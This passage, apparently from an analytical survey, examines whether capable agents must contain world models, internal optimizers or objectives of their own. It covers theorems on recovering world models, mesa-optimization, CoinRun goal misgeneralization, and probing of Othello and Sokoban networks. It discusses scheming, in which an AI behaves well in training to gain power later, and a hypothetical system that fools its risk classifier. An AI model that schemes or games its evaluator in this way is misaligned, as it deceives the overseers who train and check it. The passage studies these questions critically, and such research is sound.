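Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to policies that randomize. The extension requires δ to be less than 1/2. The two sides of each bet have probabilities that add up to 1, so a policy that tosses a coin for every bet wins half the time. That is always at least half as often as the best policy, and the coin tosses reveal nothing about the environment. When δ is below 1/2, the observer can look for the value of k at which the more likely opening move changes. With N tries, the error is at most

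√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With 50 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, this comes to 0.18, compared with 0.09 for a policy that doesn't randomize.

Cifuentes also proved that the same bound holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it. A robot with a broken camera can't tell where it is, but if it moves at random for long enough, it will go east from s fifty times. Since the goals have no time limit, moving at random is optimal once the robot has made its opening move. Its only real decision is which side of the bet to take, which depends only on p.

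Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and explains that it depends on how the goals are phrased. The goals refer to the true state, so the robot can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot with a broken camera could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

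The other extension reduces the number and complexity of the goals. With 50 tries, each bet in the original proof is a composite goal with 2^50 sequences (about 10^15), one for every pattern of successes and failures. Cifuentes replaces these with goals that have only two sequences, such as one success or seven failures in a row. If p is 0.2, seven straight failures have a probability of 0.21 and eight have a probability of 0.17. The best policy therefore prefers seven failures to one success, but one success to eight failures. Only values of p between about 0.188 and 0.203 are consistent with both choices. For a fixed δ between 0 and 1/2, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n, although this version again requires a policy that doesn't randomize. For a perfect policy, the error in the original procedure already shrank in proportion to 1/n.

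The results above all require the policy to do reasonably well on every goal in a class. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, by Aran Nayebi, requires low regret only on average and allows policies to randomize. If the right side of a bet wins 90% of the time, a policy that picks the wrong side one time in ten wins 82% of the time, so its regret is about 9% of the best possible result. If the right side wins only 51% of the time, a policy that always picks the wrong side has a regret of only about 4%. Low regret therefore limits how often a policy can pick the wrong side when the odds are lopsided, but barely limits it when they are close to even.

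Nayebi's bound on the average error, leaving out a term proportional to 1/N, is

t/√N + δ̄/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) )

Here δ̄ is the average regret, and γ, between 0 and 1/2, is the margin above even odds at which a bet counts as lopsided. With γ = 0.25, c is 2/3 and t is about 1.7. An average regret of 0.05 then adds 0.075 to the bound, no matter how many tries there are. Under the original theorem's stronger assumption, by contrast, deeper goals eventually remove the error for any δ below 1.

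Nayebi also shows that knowing the exact transition probabilities isn't enough to answer some causal questions. For example, if the robot goes east and slips, the probabilities don't determine whether it would also have slipped going north at that moment.

### One reward, or a full set of values

Two other papers change the evidence available to the observer. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and instead consider a policy that maximizes a single reward function. The observer first treats all transition functions as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. With n states and m actions, the optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

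The proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping the effects of "east" and "north" in one state swaps those two actions in the optimal policy for that state. Each of the m^n possible policies is therefore optimal in an equally large share of environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of m^n. For a robot with 100 squares and four moves, that is 200 bits, the length of the policy written as a table with 2 bits per square. The environment has 39,600 independent probabilities, so 200 bits determine very little about them. The result doesn't apply to an observer who already knows that "east" usually leads east, because that knowledge breaks the symmetry. Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claim about the form of a policy's internal model.

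In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give the observer much more. Many training methods produce Q-values, which estimate the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s while pursuing goal g, with later rewards discounted. The Q-value of an action is the average worth of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

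M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Normally, a learner uses experience of the environment to find Q. Letcher and colleagues instead keep Q fixed and solve for P, using an algorithm they call P-learning.

Suppose that going east can lead to square A, B or C, worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 for the robot's current goal, and that the Q-value of east is 0.8. The robot might reach A three times out of four and B otherwise, or it might reach A and C equally often. Both give an average of 0.8. If the squares are worth 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for a second goal, the Q-value of east for that goal is 0.3 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so we can use it to tell which case is right.

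Each goal generally adds one equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite stochastic environment, as many goals as states are enough to recover the world model, provided that the goals' rewards are sufficiently different. If actions have certain outcomes, a single goal is usually enough, because the observer only has to find the state whose value matches the Q-value. This fails when several states have the same value, as in a maze that rewards only reaching the exit, where all squares at the same distance from the exit have equal value.

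In experiments, far fewer goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues recovered the transition function of a small four-room grid world almost perfectly from one goal when moves had certain outcomes, four when wind pushed the agent around, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, four goals were enough for an accurate model. Policies trained entirely inside this extracted model were nearly optimal at reaching specified speeds, although the original agent had trained only on reaching positions.

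Q-values are part of an agent's internals, so this result comes closer to decodability than the theorems about choices do. But decoding the world model requires solving a system of equations, using the reward function and the policy as well as the Q-values. It works equally well whether the Q-values are stored in a table or computed by a neural network.

### A lookup table indexed by goals

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to generalize to long tasks must have learned a world model, which they contrast with Brooks's claim that intelligent behavior does not require one. Their proof establishes that the policy contains the information needed to recover a world model. But the theorem defines an agent as any function from histories and goals to actions, which includes a lookup table with a row for every combination of history and goal. If the rows hold the best actions,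 the table's failure rate is zero, and an observer can recover an accurate world model from it.

The size objection is strong against a table that covers the full class of goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. In the experimental environment, which has 20 states and 5 actions, writing down a typical composite goal of depth two would take more than 10^60 bits. A table could not have a row for each of these goals, but an agent also could not receive most of them as input.

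The proof uses only a small part of this class, and a table for that part is easy to build. The environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 50 tries, each combination needs 50 rows, one for every k from 0 to 49, and each row stores one bit for which side of the bet to take. That makes 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Another 1,200 bits can store which action to take in each state to get back to each of the others. A machine with these tables and one bit of memory, to record that it has made its opening move, plays every bet in the proof perfectly.

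The theorem therefore shows that a world model is recoverable, but not that it is decodable, causally used or modular. Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because the activations determine the policy. That is true of the activations across all goals taken together. But the table consults only one row per bet, and a probe could learn from that row only whether p is above or below one threshold. The table also has no single place where an experimenter could change p from 0.7 to 0.4. Making the robot bet as if p were 0.4 would require flipping 15 rows, and flipping only some of them could leave bets that don't correspond to any probability.

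Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also worry that the tests researchers use to show that a model is causally used are circular, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to an altered internal state already assumes a causal world model. This objection seems too strong, because such a test can fail. The lookup table would fail it, since it has no internal state that changes all the related bets together when altered.

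Compressing the table brings it closer to containing a model. Each block of 50 rows consists of a run of "more than" followed by a run of "at most", so a programmer can replace the block with the value of k where the answer switches, which takes 6 bits. This shrinks the table from 100,000 bits to 12,000 and leaves a list of the transition probabilities, rounded to about the nearest fiftieth. In this form the model is decodable and causally used, since changing a stored 35 to a 20 changes all the related bets in the right way. Here a limit on description length would favor an explicit model.

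Compression would not favor search, because the compressed program answers a bet by comparing a stored number with k. It doesn't need to plan its route back to s either, because Cifuentes's proof shows that random moves achieve these goals as reliably as any others. The theorem also doesn't show whether the agent represents an objective, because the observer already knows the goal and supplies it as an input.

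### Memory, modules and the choice of tests

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state. Cifuentes's answer depends on goals that refer to the true state, while Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* gives an answer based only on what the agent can observe. Nayebi defines a test as a series of actions and a possible result, such as turning left, going forward and seeing the exit. Before the actions take place, the agent bets on whether the result will occur. A predictive world model is then any internal mechanism sufficient to determine the probabilities of such results.

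Bets at even odds show only whether each probability is above or below 1/2. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the best bets are identical on every test although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the observer has to make the agent choose between betting on each test and entering lotteries with known odds, much as the robot had to choose between a door and various sure rewards. With K lotteries whose winning probabilities are evenly spaced and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

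The memory theorem concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose the robot is in a blank corridor, and turning left leads to the exit with probability 0.9 if it passed a marked square earlier and 0.1 if it didn't. If its memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet the same way after both, and its regret, averaged over the two, is at least 0.44. A policy with lower regret on such cases must therefore have different memory states for them. In general, the average regret is at least

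q · c/2

where q is the share of cases in which the memory merges two histories that call for opposite, lopsided bets, and c is as in the earlier bound. If these cases make up 1% of the evaluation, a policy that merges all of them may have an average regret of only 0.0044. Like the earlier result on minimal memory, the theorem guarantees little about distinctions that rarely matter.

This goes further than the 2025 theorem, because the corridor looks the same in both cases, so a physical robot that bets correctly must be in a different internal state in each. But the theorem places no other condition on the memory. A robot could satisfy it by recording everything it has seen and looking up the entire record in a table, or by storing only the correct bet for each test. The theorem shows that some internal state encodes the distinction and that the bets depend on it, but not that the robot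 computes any predictions.

Nayebi's "informational modularity" result is weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't require the memory to have separate parts for separate kinds of tests. Suppose the tests fall into blocks, such as questions about doors and questions about lamps. If average regret over all the tests is low, it must also be fairly low within each block, though the bound is looser for blocks that make up a smaller share of the tests. The memory therefore can't often merge histories that matter for any one block. But a robot could remember which of two doors is open and whether a lamp is on with a single memory cell that has four values, assigned in any order. This memory satisfies the result, although no part of it is about the door alone.

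Another corollary shows that the memory must register hidden conditions, such as whether the floors are icy today, when those conditions reverse which bet is right. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions. Two agents with vanishing regret will also have matching memory states, up to relabeling, if neither stores any distinction the tests don't require. Neither result constrains where the system stores the information or how the system processes it.

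The conclusions of these theorems depend heavily on the choice of tests. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test, and the tests here are direct questions about the future. The agent answers by reporting a bit that has no effect on the environment, then carries out prescribed actions. A forecaster who never decided how to act could score perfectly. Nayebi defends the reported bit by arguing that any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts. This argument makes the bit harmless, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain bets with the right odds. The 2025 theorem has a similar problem because it relies on goals such as failing at least 16 times out of 50, which engineers don't usually give a robot.

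Richens and colleagues suggest looking for other sets of simple tasks that would also imply a world model. Letcher and colleagues' experiments are some evidence that ordinary tasks can be enough. Four position goals determined the dynamics of a simulated arm well enough to plan movements at specified speeds. But Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics from the agent's Q-values, which contain much more information than its actions. With actions alone, a handful of ordinary goals may leave most of the environment undetermined, as the 200 bits from a single reward function do.

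## Whether training for general competence produces internal optimizers

The theorems about world models don't show that a competent policy searches for plans or has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training for general competence might produce both. They call the training process, usually gradient descent, the base optimizer, and the measure it improves the base objective. An internal optimizer compares candidates by an internal objective, which they call the "mesa-objective". Programmers write the base objective, but the internal one is whatever gave good results in training.

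Hubinger and colleagues call an objective that an observer infers from a system's behavior a behavioral objective. Every system has one. An observer can describe even a bottle cap as pursuing the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap. But only a system that searches has an internal objective, and the cap doesn't search, although its designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle.

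### From varied tasks to internal search

Apart from the point about compression, their argument has five steps:

1. Training selects networks that do well in many different situations.
2. Doing well in all of them takes optimization at run time, because training can't prepare a good response to each.
3. Gradient descent can find a network that does this by searching.
4. The search compares candidates by an objective represented in the network.
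5. That objective is the network's own. It stays the same from one situation to the next, and it may differ from the base objective.

To support the claim about run time, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose that there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that training can spend P bits. It can spend f(x) of them on a network that does x bits of optimization of its own in whatever situation it meets, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

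(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and they assume that training picks the x that makes this largest. Take P = 100,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 200 situations the best x is 10, and each situation gets 505 bits instead of the 500 it would get without internal optimization. With 2,000 situations the best x is 100, and each gets 100 bits instead of 50.

The result depends mainly on dividing by N, which is wrong wherever one simple rule covers many situations, as the compass rule does on open grids. It also depends on how many extra bits a network needs before its search is useful at all. If it needs another 50,000 bits, internal optimization isn't worthwhile until there are about 1,400 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

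Gradient descent also improves a network by small changes, so it has to pass through networks that contain only part of a search process. If those partial versions are useless, training may never reach a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make internal search more likely, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute. They also suspect that learning to predict people, who plan, gives a network machinery it could reuse for its own planning. Narrow tasks make internal search less likely. So does attaching an external search program, as in AlphaGo Zero, because the network then gains less from searching internally.

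In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks were collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. They made an exception for games like chess, where a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well. It is unclear whether Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned one.

### Learning algorithms inside transformers

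Experiments on in-context learning are good evidence that gradient descent can find an optimization procedure nobody programmed. In in-context learning, a transformer gets better at a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers to predict y for a new x, given example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from a linear function that differed from input to input. Transformers combine information from different parts of their input through an operation called attention. Networks with a simplified form of attention made nearly the same predictions as a model fitted to the examples by gradient descent.

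The algebra makes this less surprising. A learner that starts from w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size η on the squared error predicts

η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A layer of simplified attention can compute this sum by comparing the new x with each example's x and adding up the y values in proportion to the match. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.1, the prediction for x = 3 is 3. More layers can carry out more steps, which give 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

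This supports the step about what gradient descent can find, at least for simple problems, but it gives less support to the step about a represented objective. The procedure reduces the squared error, but no part of the layer has to calculate that error or use it to compare candidates. The objective is built into the update formula, so changing the objective would require replacing the formula. The objective is also only to fit the examples in the current input, which is far from steering the world. It is less clear how well this account describes large language models, which use full attention and train on text.

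### Coherent choices without a stored utility function

Coherence theorems provide a separate argument for objectives. Suppose a robot prefers square A to B, B to C and C to A, and spends one unit of battery on each move to a square it prefers. It can go around the cycle and end where it began with three fewer units of battery. Staying put would have been better whatever happened, so its strategy is dominated. People often conclude that any agent that avoids dominated strategies must choose as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

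The mathematics doesn't establish that conclusion. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The usual theorems assume, among other things, that preferences are complete, so that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose a robot has no settled preference between a full battery and a full toolbox, and still has none when the battery loses a little charge. It might swap the battery for the toolbox, then the toolbox for a slightly emptier battery, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. One reviewer of *Selection Theorems* added that the theorems assume preferences that never change and don't depend on the path taken, and that financial markets are hard to exploit without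 fitting this description.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* contains a proof based on roughly this game. A box holds an unknown whole number. A player can refuse to play, or name a number, winning 1 point if it isn't the one in the box and losing 100 if it is. Refusing isn't dominated, because the box could hold any number the player might name. Yet nobody who maximizes expected utility would refuse. At most 101 numbers can each have a probability of 1/101 or more, so some number is less likely than that, and naming it has a positive expected score. The example needs infinitely many possibilities. If there were only 50 numbers, a player who thought them equally likely would be right to refuse.

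Even a perfect coherence theorem would show only that an observer can recover an objective from a system's choices, not that the system stores one. Suppose a robot must choose between any two of 24 objects. A table with one row for each of the 276 pairs can rank the objects consistently, and an observer can then write down 24 scores that the table's choices maximize, though the table contains no scores. An engineer could make the lowest-ranked object the favorite by changing one number in a program that stores scores, but would have to change 23 rows in the table.

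In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on another object. After training, they had each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. They used the choices from three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would usually choose in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although training did not reward consistent choices between objects.

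An agent with a stored objective would behave this way. So would an agent that moved toward whatever its image detectors responded to most strongly, if they responded more strongly to crosses than to rings. Ranking objects by response strength gives consistent choices without any search.

Brown and Young also predicted the preferences from the training history alone. They gave each agent ten numbers, one for each color and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and training raises the numbers for the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross sets red to 2 and cross to 2. A red plus sign then starts with a value of 2, so training on it adds 1 to each of its features, giving red 3 and plus 1. Without the first stage, both would have been 2, so the earlier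 training leaves the shared feature higher and the new one lower. The number for cross stays at 2. Brown and Young saw all three patterns in their agents. With these numbers, the agent would now choose a red cross, worth 5, about 2.7 times as often as the red plus sign it trained on last, worth 4.

The ten numbers belong to the researchers' model of the agent. They didn't look for them among the network's 4.8 million parameters.

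### Many drives instead of one objective

Preferences that persist from earlier training are consistent with learned behavior that has no single objective. The most obvious candidate for such an objective is reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding some of its actions, won't generally produce reward optimizers. He defines these as agents that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

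The reason lies in how the reward enters training. In the simplest methods, after the network takes action a in situation s and collects a total reward R, its parameters θ change by

α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to that action and α sets the size of the change. Doubling the reward doubles the change. The network never has to receive R as an input or predict it. In a passage that *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes with approval, Turner describes reward as "chiseling cognition" into the network.

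Turner later noted that the essay is about methods of this kind, which don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaGo Zero is an obvious candidate for such an algorithm, because its search picks moves by their predicted chance of winning. But its engineers built that search, so it is little evidence about what networks develop by themselves. Turner also defines a reward optimizer purely by its behavior, and he points out that an agent could be one without representing reward or searching for it. Even if he is right about reward, a network could still have some other internal objective.

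Shard theory holds that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the kinds of situation where they were active. A robot on a grid might learn to approach a marked square when it sees one, to head for the corner where squares usually are when it doesn't, and to back out of dead ends. Each drive would be at most a small piece of agent structure. Filan (2023), interviewing Quintin Pope, one of the theory's main proponents, asked whether advanced AI would look like coherent utility optimization or more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The maze network that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner looks more like the second.

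When a system's drives conflict, it can go back and forth between them and lose reward, so training should remove the conflicts that come up often, but not those that never come up. Brown and Young's agents were more consistent than a loose bundle of drives would likely be, but every test used a small maze with two objects. The situation hardly changed, so the tests could have missed drives that depend on it.

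### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known evidence about learned goals comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

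Some researchers conclude that the network learned a wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". But a network that keeps moving right and jumps over obstacles would behave the same way without representing the end of the level or searching for a way to reach it.

One follow-up experiment supports something closer to the heuristic. The training method uses two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just left of the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those estimates. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it kept going right, through the wall and away from the positions the critic rated highest. So the training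 system contained an explicit estimate of what was worth reaching, but the actor's moves didn't follow it.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment. The trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that cycled through moving right, jumping right and ducking right got it in 55.50%. This shows that the agent's success with coins depends little on looking for them. The agent may still have been better than the program at reaching the end, since many coins lie on the way and can be collected without getting there.

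In the original study, failures became much rarer when the coin was in a random place in only 2% of training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues ran their own version for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, the agent went for coins anywhere. Either a stored goal of reaching the coin or a habit of approaching coin-shaped things would explain this.

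Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. They compare the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would produce a given path with the probability that an arbitrary policy would, and count the system as goal-directed if the first is higher. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a policy that kept going to the goal's old location was an agent. A lookup table that produced the same path would get the same probability. They say their work doesn't demonstrate internal optimization.

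A decision tree can fail in a similar way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy that is a readable tree of simple tests, with no search. The researchers trained it on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. They could see from the tree that it hadn't learned the general task, and it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Strictly, getting stuck is a failure of ability, whereas the CoinRun network still played well when it failed.

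### Counting possible objectives

According to a well-known argument, if a network does have an internal objective, it will probably be the wrong one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Joe Carlsmith applied it to scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. In this version, very many objectives would lead a schemer to behave well in training, but few would lead an honest AI to do so, so training should usually produce schemers.

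*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with a parody of the counting argument. There are 100 million problems that involve adding two four-digit numbers, and in one experiment a network trained on 992 of them. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and almost none of those functions get even half of the other problems right. By the counting argument's reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but it learns to add. Networks can fail in this way, since researchers have deliberately trained some that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, but ordinary training avoids such networks.

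Evan Hubinger and others replied that the argument should count programs or parameter settings, because many of them compute the same function. A list of 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, while a program that adds might take 1,000. Among programs of 20,000 bits, where the unused bits can be anything, the adder has about 2^13,000 times as many versions as the list. This count predicts that the network learns to add, so the parody no longer works.

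But the count then depends on more than how many wrong and right objectives there are. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the count still favors wrong objectives, because a program that takes its goal from whatever bits happen to be in memory is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". The commenter accepted that this assumes a system that can already see it should give the right answers in training whatever its goal, which is far beyond the CoinRun networks. Another noted that astronomically many odd rules fit CoinRun training levels with 2% of the coins moved, yet the network learned to go for the coin. Hubinger himself thinks we don't yet understand real parameter settings well enough to count them.

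Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that there is an objective to count. Their view, goal reductionism, is that a network learns heuristics for different situations, and statements about its goals only summarize its behavior. This can't be true of every program, since the grid robot's searching program does store its goal. It may be true of many networks. One reason to think so is that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it means storing information that might matter for some other goal, and that information does little to help a network trained on one task.

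### Where a lasting objective would come from

Hubinger and colleagues explain why any internal objective a network develops could differ from the base objective. Suppose a lamp turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed, and only then. A network that maximizes presses and one that maximizes light would behave identically. Training may also favor substitute objectives that are easier to compute. For example, a child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts doesn't need to work out that an injury might slightly lower its chance of having children twenty years later.

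These explanations assume a network that already searches with an objective, and I think their weakest step is the move from running a search to having a lasting objective. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Belrose and Pope describe a system that searches with an explicit objective but doesn't pursue that objective in the ordinary sense. A hospital system asks a language model for N treatment plans, has a classifier estimate the risk of a malpractice lawsuit for each, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With N = 1 the objective has no effect, and with N = 1,000 the system still picks a plan that the language model would have written anyway. With an enormous N it would probably find plans that fool the classifier, such as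 cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would ever blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits. They concede that a real internal optimizer would probably be more complex. One that predicted the results of its plans with a world model would come closer to pursuing its objective in the ordinary sense.

The structure that training for general competence favors depends on what varies in training. If the environments vary but the goal stays the same, the goal can be built into the network's responses, as may have happened in the CoinRun network, and search helps only where no simple rule works. If the goals vary too, the network has to get the goal from its input. When the goal is given only once, at the start of a long task, the network must also keep it in memory, where an experimenter might find and overwrite it. This stored goal would be a represented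 objective, and the next instruction would replace it.

Training for general competence gives some reason to expect search on tasks without shortcuts, and a better reason to expect that part of the network stores the current goal. It gives very little reason to expect the network to have an objective of its own. The closest example in these experiments is the preference for crosses that Brown and Young's agents kept after training on something else, but those agents never received a goal as an input. A stronger test would use a network that does receive its goal as an input, and check whether it keeps steering toward the same outcome when that goal changes.

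## Planning found inside game-playing networks

A network's moves can't show whether it planned them, so researchers have looked for plans inside trained networks. Most of this work uses board games and puzzles, which have simple rules and clear right answers. This research relies on three kinds of test.

Probing tests whether a plan can be decoded from a network by training a probe to predict the network's later moves from its current internal state. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't plan. On a fully visible board, the current position already determines the later moves of a policy that doesn't randomize. The compass rule never looks ahead, but a probe that could make a few comparisons would predict its whole route from four stored coordinates. Researchers therefore use very simple probes and compare them with probes trained on the raw board or on an untrained network. If the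 comparison probes do much worse, the trained network has done some of the predicting itself.

Accuracy can also be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a probe labels each square with the direction of the next push there, or with "never", and "never" is correct for 90% of squares. A probe that always answers "never" is then 90% accurate. The macro F1 score avoids this problem by scoring each label separately, counting both missed cases and false positives, and averaging the results. The probe that always answers "never" gets 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, an average of 0.19.

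Researchers test whether a network causally uses a plan by changing the internal state that appears to represent it. Since any large change can disrupt a network, they compare the result with the effect of random changes of similar size. The choice of state also matters, because every network has some internal state that determines its next move, and overwriting that state changes the move whether or not the network looked ahead.

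The remaining test is to give the network extra time to compute before it moves, which should help a planner and make no difference to the compass rule. An observer can run this test without looking inside the network, so passing it doesn't establish that a plan is decodable, causally used or modular. A large enough lookup table could also pass by storing better moves for repeated observations. None of the three tests checks modularity directly, which requires removing or replacing a part and seeing what else changes.

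### Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board, and a disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a language model, Othello-GPT, trained on lists of moves to predict a legal next move. Although the model was never shown the board, a non-linear probe could read the board from its activations with high accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the model's predictions could change to fit it.

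Linear probes did poorly in that study because of how it labeled the tiles, although the result had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) labeled each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black, white or empty, and a linear probe could then read the board. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and odd turns are +1 and even turns are −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of two such numbers gives their product. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

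Researchers then disagreed about how the network works out the state of the board. A person would replay the game, flipping discs in order. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with one layer, too few to replay dozens of moves one after another. That network presumably adds up clues from separate moves. In 2024, researchers who examined individual neurons argued that the larger network also relies on many local rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents Othello-GPT as a compelling case of a network that maintains an up-to-date internal representation of a changing world.

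These positions are partly compatible, because the board state can be decoded from the network and affect its output regardless of how the network computes it. They differ on whether the network has a general rule for what a move does, which a full world model would need. Othello-GPT is also not evidence of planning, because its training rewarded legal moves, not good ones.

### Sokoban and extra thinking time

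Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Rusch and colleagues used, is a better place to look for planning because a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called the DRC on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which supplies no model of the game and no planning procedure. The DRC keeps a list of numbers for each square of the board and updates each list from those of nearby squares. The main version runs its three layers three times per move and carries its memory over to the next move.

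Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. The next best network solved 96%, and one with a built-in way to simulate the future solved 84%. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

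They also held the player still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. This raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but it didn't help a simpler recurrent network whose memory had no grid. Heuristics that improve an answer a little each time they run could produce the same gain, so the result doesn't settle whether the DRC plans.

### Reading and rewriting a plan

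In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a DRC's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and took as input the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Probes that also received the eight surrounding squares did hardly any better, so the network stores its prediction for a square at that square. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

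The researchers then built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be moved along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations at the squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

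In the last layer, interventions succeeded in 98.8% of levels for player routes and 80.6% for box routes. Control vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% is an average over five sets of random vectors, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have worked in most of the levels. The box-route results are therefore better evidence, despite their lower success rate.

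Bush and colleagues also held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans they decoded matched the network's later moves better as the rounds went on. During training, the network became able to benefit from extra time around the same time that its plans became decodable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar probes on standard hard levels. To raise a probe's reading for some label to a chosen value α, they made the smallest change to the internal state h that would do it:

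h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for that label. If p = (3, 4), the current reading is 5 and α is 30, the change is 25/25 times p, so they add (3, 4). They counted how often the network's action then changed to match:

| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score (%) | Actions changed as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push at each square | 86.4 | 49.3 |
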